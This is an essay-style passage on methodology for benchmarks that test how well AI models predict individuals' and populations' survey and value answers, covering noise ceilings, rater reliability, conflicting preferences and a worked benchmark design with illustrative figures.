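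A model with little information about people has a lower maximum accuracy. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) separates prediction error into the part that a better model could remove using the same inputs and the part that no model could. An accuracy of 55% would be excellent for a model that uses past returns to predict whether a share price will rise, but terrible for one that uses the masses and positions of the sun and planets to predict the Earth's movement. The researchers estimate the best possible accuracy with a lookup table, which gives the best single prediction for each combination of inputs. For a model that gets only age group and party, a benchmark could predict the most common answer for each combination of the two, as long as each combination includes enough people.

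### Three possible targets

The right ceiling also depends on whether the model should match one person's answers, the distribution of answers in a population, or the judgement people would reach after careful thought. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes some studies of simulated participants that check predictions for each individual and others that compare whole distributions. A model that does well on one of these tests may do poorly on the other.

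When a person answers inconsistently, the best possible score for predicting their answers is lower, and it is harder to learn what they usually think. A benchmark can reduce this problem by asking for probabilities and scoring them against several of the person's answers.

Random error hardly affects a population's average on a rating scale, but it makes opinions look more varied than they are. The observed standard deviation is the true one divided by the square root of the reliability. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.64, people's true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.8. A model that predicted every true score perfectly would therefore seem to understate the variety of opinion by a fifth. That would be a fault in a model meant to simulate raw survey data, but not in one meant to describe how far people's usual views differ.

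This effect is probably too small to explain the narrow answers that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found. Random error would have to make up 56% of the variance in a real employee's answers to account for the whole gap between simulated and real employees.

Random error also weakens the measured correlations between people's opinions. In Park's data, attitudes were less closely tied to political ideology among people than in the simulation. If attitudes and ideology both had a reliability of 0.76, random error alone would reduce a true correlation of 0.34 to the 0.26 found among people. Some of what looks like stereotyping by the model may therefore come from random error in the human answers.

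With yes-or-no answers, random mistakes make small minorities look larger than they are. If 2% of people hold a view and everyone ticks the wrong box 5% of the time, 6.8% will appear to hold it. A model that correctly estimated 2% would appear to miss most of the minority.

To estimate a population's average opinion, Hullman's team favour statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a larger set of model predictions, over assuming that a model can stand in for people. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of a large population supports a policy. For a sample of real people from that population, the model predicts 62%, but only 55% say yes. In the simplest version, the researcher subtracts the 7-point gap from 60% and estimates 53%. Random variation in people's answers makes the gap harder to measure precisely but doesn't bias the correction.

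A considered judgement is the hardest target, because people's answers may not reflect it. Someone may repeat a hasty view for years, then abandon it after an hour's thought. High reliability would not show that the view was hasty, and a model that predicted the considered view would be marked wrong when scored against the earlier answers.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, consider how to score a model when people disagree. They recommend scoring it against each rater separately and averaging the scores if there is no objectively correct answer, or if a mistake on an obvious case is more harmful than one on a borderline case. With this method, a model that calls a reply harmless scores much lower if 90% of raters called it harmful than if 60% did, whereas scoring against the majority vote would treat the two mistakes as equal.

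The remaining case is a benchmark that assumes moral questions have correct answers, has no independent way to check them, and counts all mistakes equally. Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel, however large, guarantees the right score in this case. Suppose 90% of human labels are correct. A model that is always right matches 90% of them. A model that is right only 80% of the time can also match 90% if it repeats every human mistake and adds as many of its own. Using a noise ceiling to distinguish these two models requires an assumption about how a model's mistakes relate to people's.

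### Which of a person's answers to follow

An AI system that acts for someone, or that learns from their choices, needs a rule for conflicting answers. Keswani and colleagues ask whether it should follow the earlier preference, the later one, a combination or neither. They argue that the right choice depends on why the preference changed.

One argument for following the latest answer is that people are entitled to change their minds. Someone who now thinks a medical resource should be shared more equally would have good reason to object if a system kept applying their old view. Some training methods already give more weight to recent choices. But most of the changes in the retests and panels were temporary, so the latest answer will often reflect random variation. It also predicts the person's next answer less well than their most frequent answer does.

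The most frequent answer is therefore a good choice for people whose views are steady, and it stops one tired or careless session from changing what the system does. But it responds slowly to real change. If someone says yes nine times and then no three times in a row, yes is still the most frequent answer. A person with a 90% chance of saying yes each time would give three noes in a row only once in a thousand tries, so this person has probably changed their mind. Frequency also doesn't show whether people approve of their own habits. Someone might favour the younger patient nearly every time and still think that age should not matter.

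This is the main argument for giving more weight to reflective answers. Some participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer features. Their later choices would be the better guide if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier choices would be better if they were tired. Developers might also call an answer reflective because they agree with it. The experiments on reflection give little reason to assume that a minute of reflection does much to settle people's answers.

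A more respectful method is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by and why. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people who weigh many features and recording their reasons as well as their choices. The system should show both answers with equal prominence. In the Swedish experiment, people defended answers they had not given, which suggests that showing only one answer could influence what they say.

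If someone is evenly torn, any single answer misrepresents them, so a system should follow none of their answers. It could instead report the conflict or leave the decision to the person. Keswani and colleagues add that some people may not have formed a preference yet and may need to consider more cases first. But some decisions, such as who receives a kidney, can't wait. For these, using a rule or a lottery that people accepted beforehand seems more honest than claiming to know what they prefer.

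A person's most frequent answer is a reasonable default when little is at stake. A system should switch to a newer answer once the person keeps giving it or explains the change, and should ask again when a serious decision depends on answers that are nearly evenly split. Researchers who only want to measure how well a model predicts a person's answers don't have to pick a single answer, because they can score the model's probabilities against all of them.

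### A worked design for a value benchmark

Suppose a team wants to test how well a model predicts individuals' answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about values. Existing benchmarks offer few good examples of human baselines to copy. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that work with images and text, and only 49 reported a human baseline. Of those 49, only one stated a time limit for the human participants, and one gave the screen resolution.

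**People and conditions.** *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The education requirement makes sense for tests of ability, but in a value benchmark it would exclude people whose values count as much as anyone's. This team therefore recruits 500 adults who represent the whole adult population. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, lists details that would be just as useful here, including the number of participants, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests.

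**Repeats and intervals.** Everyone answers all 100 questions, then answers them again two weeks later in a new order. Ten questions also appear twice in the first session, far apart, to measure how much answers vary within minutes. Twenty questions return in a third and fourth session, also at two-week intervals, so that the team can narrow the range for the ceiling. Consider an evenly divided question with 79.5% retest agreement. If some people always give the same answer and the rest answer at random, about 77 of the 500 people should give each answer twice over the four sessions. If everyone is equally likely to depart from their usual answer, about 32 should. People may become more consistent with practice, so the team also compares agreement between the first two sessions with agreement between the last two. After each answer, people say whether they found the choice difficult, so they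 can report being torn without a third answer option.

**Number of raters.** With 500 people, the share who say yes to an evenly divided question has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. For retest agreement near 80%, it is about 3.5 points. A benchmark with less money has to choose between more people per question and more questions, and the studies disagree because they score models differently:

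- *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated ratings and measured the average error of each model's scores. Even with 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to tell two models apart reliably.
- *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) looked at how consistently repeated studies ranked systems. One rating on each of many documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of half as many.
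- Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found that the best split depends on the data and the score. For safety ratings of AI conversations, measures that compare whole distributions of answers worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item. For the accuracy of majority labels on toxic comments, one rater per item and more items worked best.

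A benchmark that measures how people's opinions are divided therefore needs dozens of people per question, far more than the usual three to five annotators. If the benchmark is only meant to rank models, adding questions may help more than adding people per question.

The team uses the most common answer to each question in one half of the sample to predict the other half's answers. It does the same with the most common answer in each demographic group, and also reports how well people's first answers predict their second ones. The model receives the same wording as the people, answers several times with the options in different orders, and gives a probability for each option.

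To estimate margins of error, the team repeatedly draws new samples of people and questions from its data, keeping each person's answers together. Each time, it recalculates the model's score and both ends of the ceiling's range. Pandita and colleagues show why keeping answers together matters. In the data on toxic comments, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy between two simulated models when the analysis ignored that the same people had rated many items. Accounting for this raised the number to 2,500. Many benchmarks skip this kind of analysis. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 16.0% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed used any statistical test.

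**Results for each question.** In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) recommends analysing patterns of disagreement as well as reporting confidence intervals. The invented results below show what an overall score can hide. The ceiling for a question can't be lower than its retest agreement or its modal baseline, so the range for the ceiling starts at whichever is higher.

| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
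|---|---|---|---|
| Modal baseline | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Retest agreement | 93% | 90% | 60% |
| Range for the ceiling | 95–96% | 90–95% | 60–72% |
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 75% | 60% |
| Normalised accuracy | 102% | 83% | 100% |
| Distance covered from modal baseline to ceiling | 0% | 56–63% | 45–100% |

The model has its lowest normalised accuracy on question B, but B also provides the clearest evidence that it can tell people apart. On question A, it does no better than giving everyone the same answer, and no model could do much better. On question C, it may already be as good as possible or less than halfway there, and the team would need more than two answers from each person to find out.
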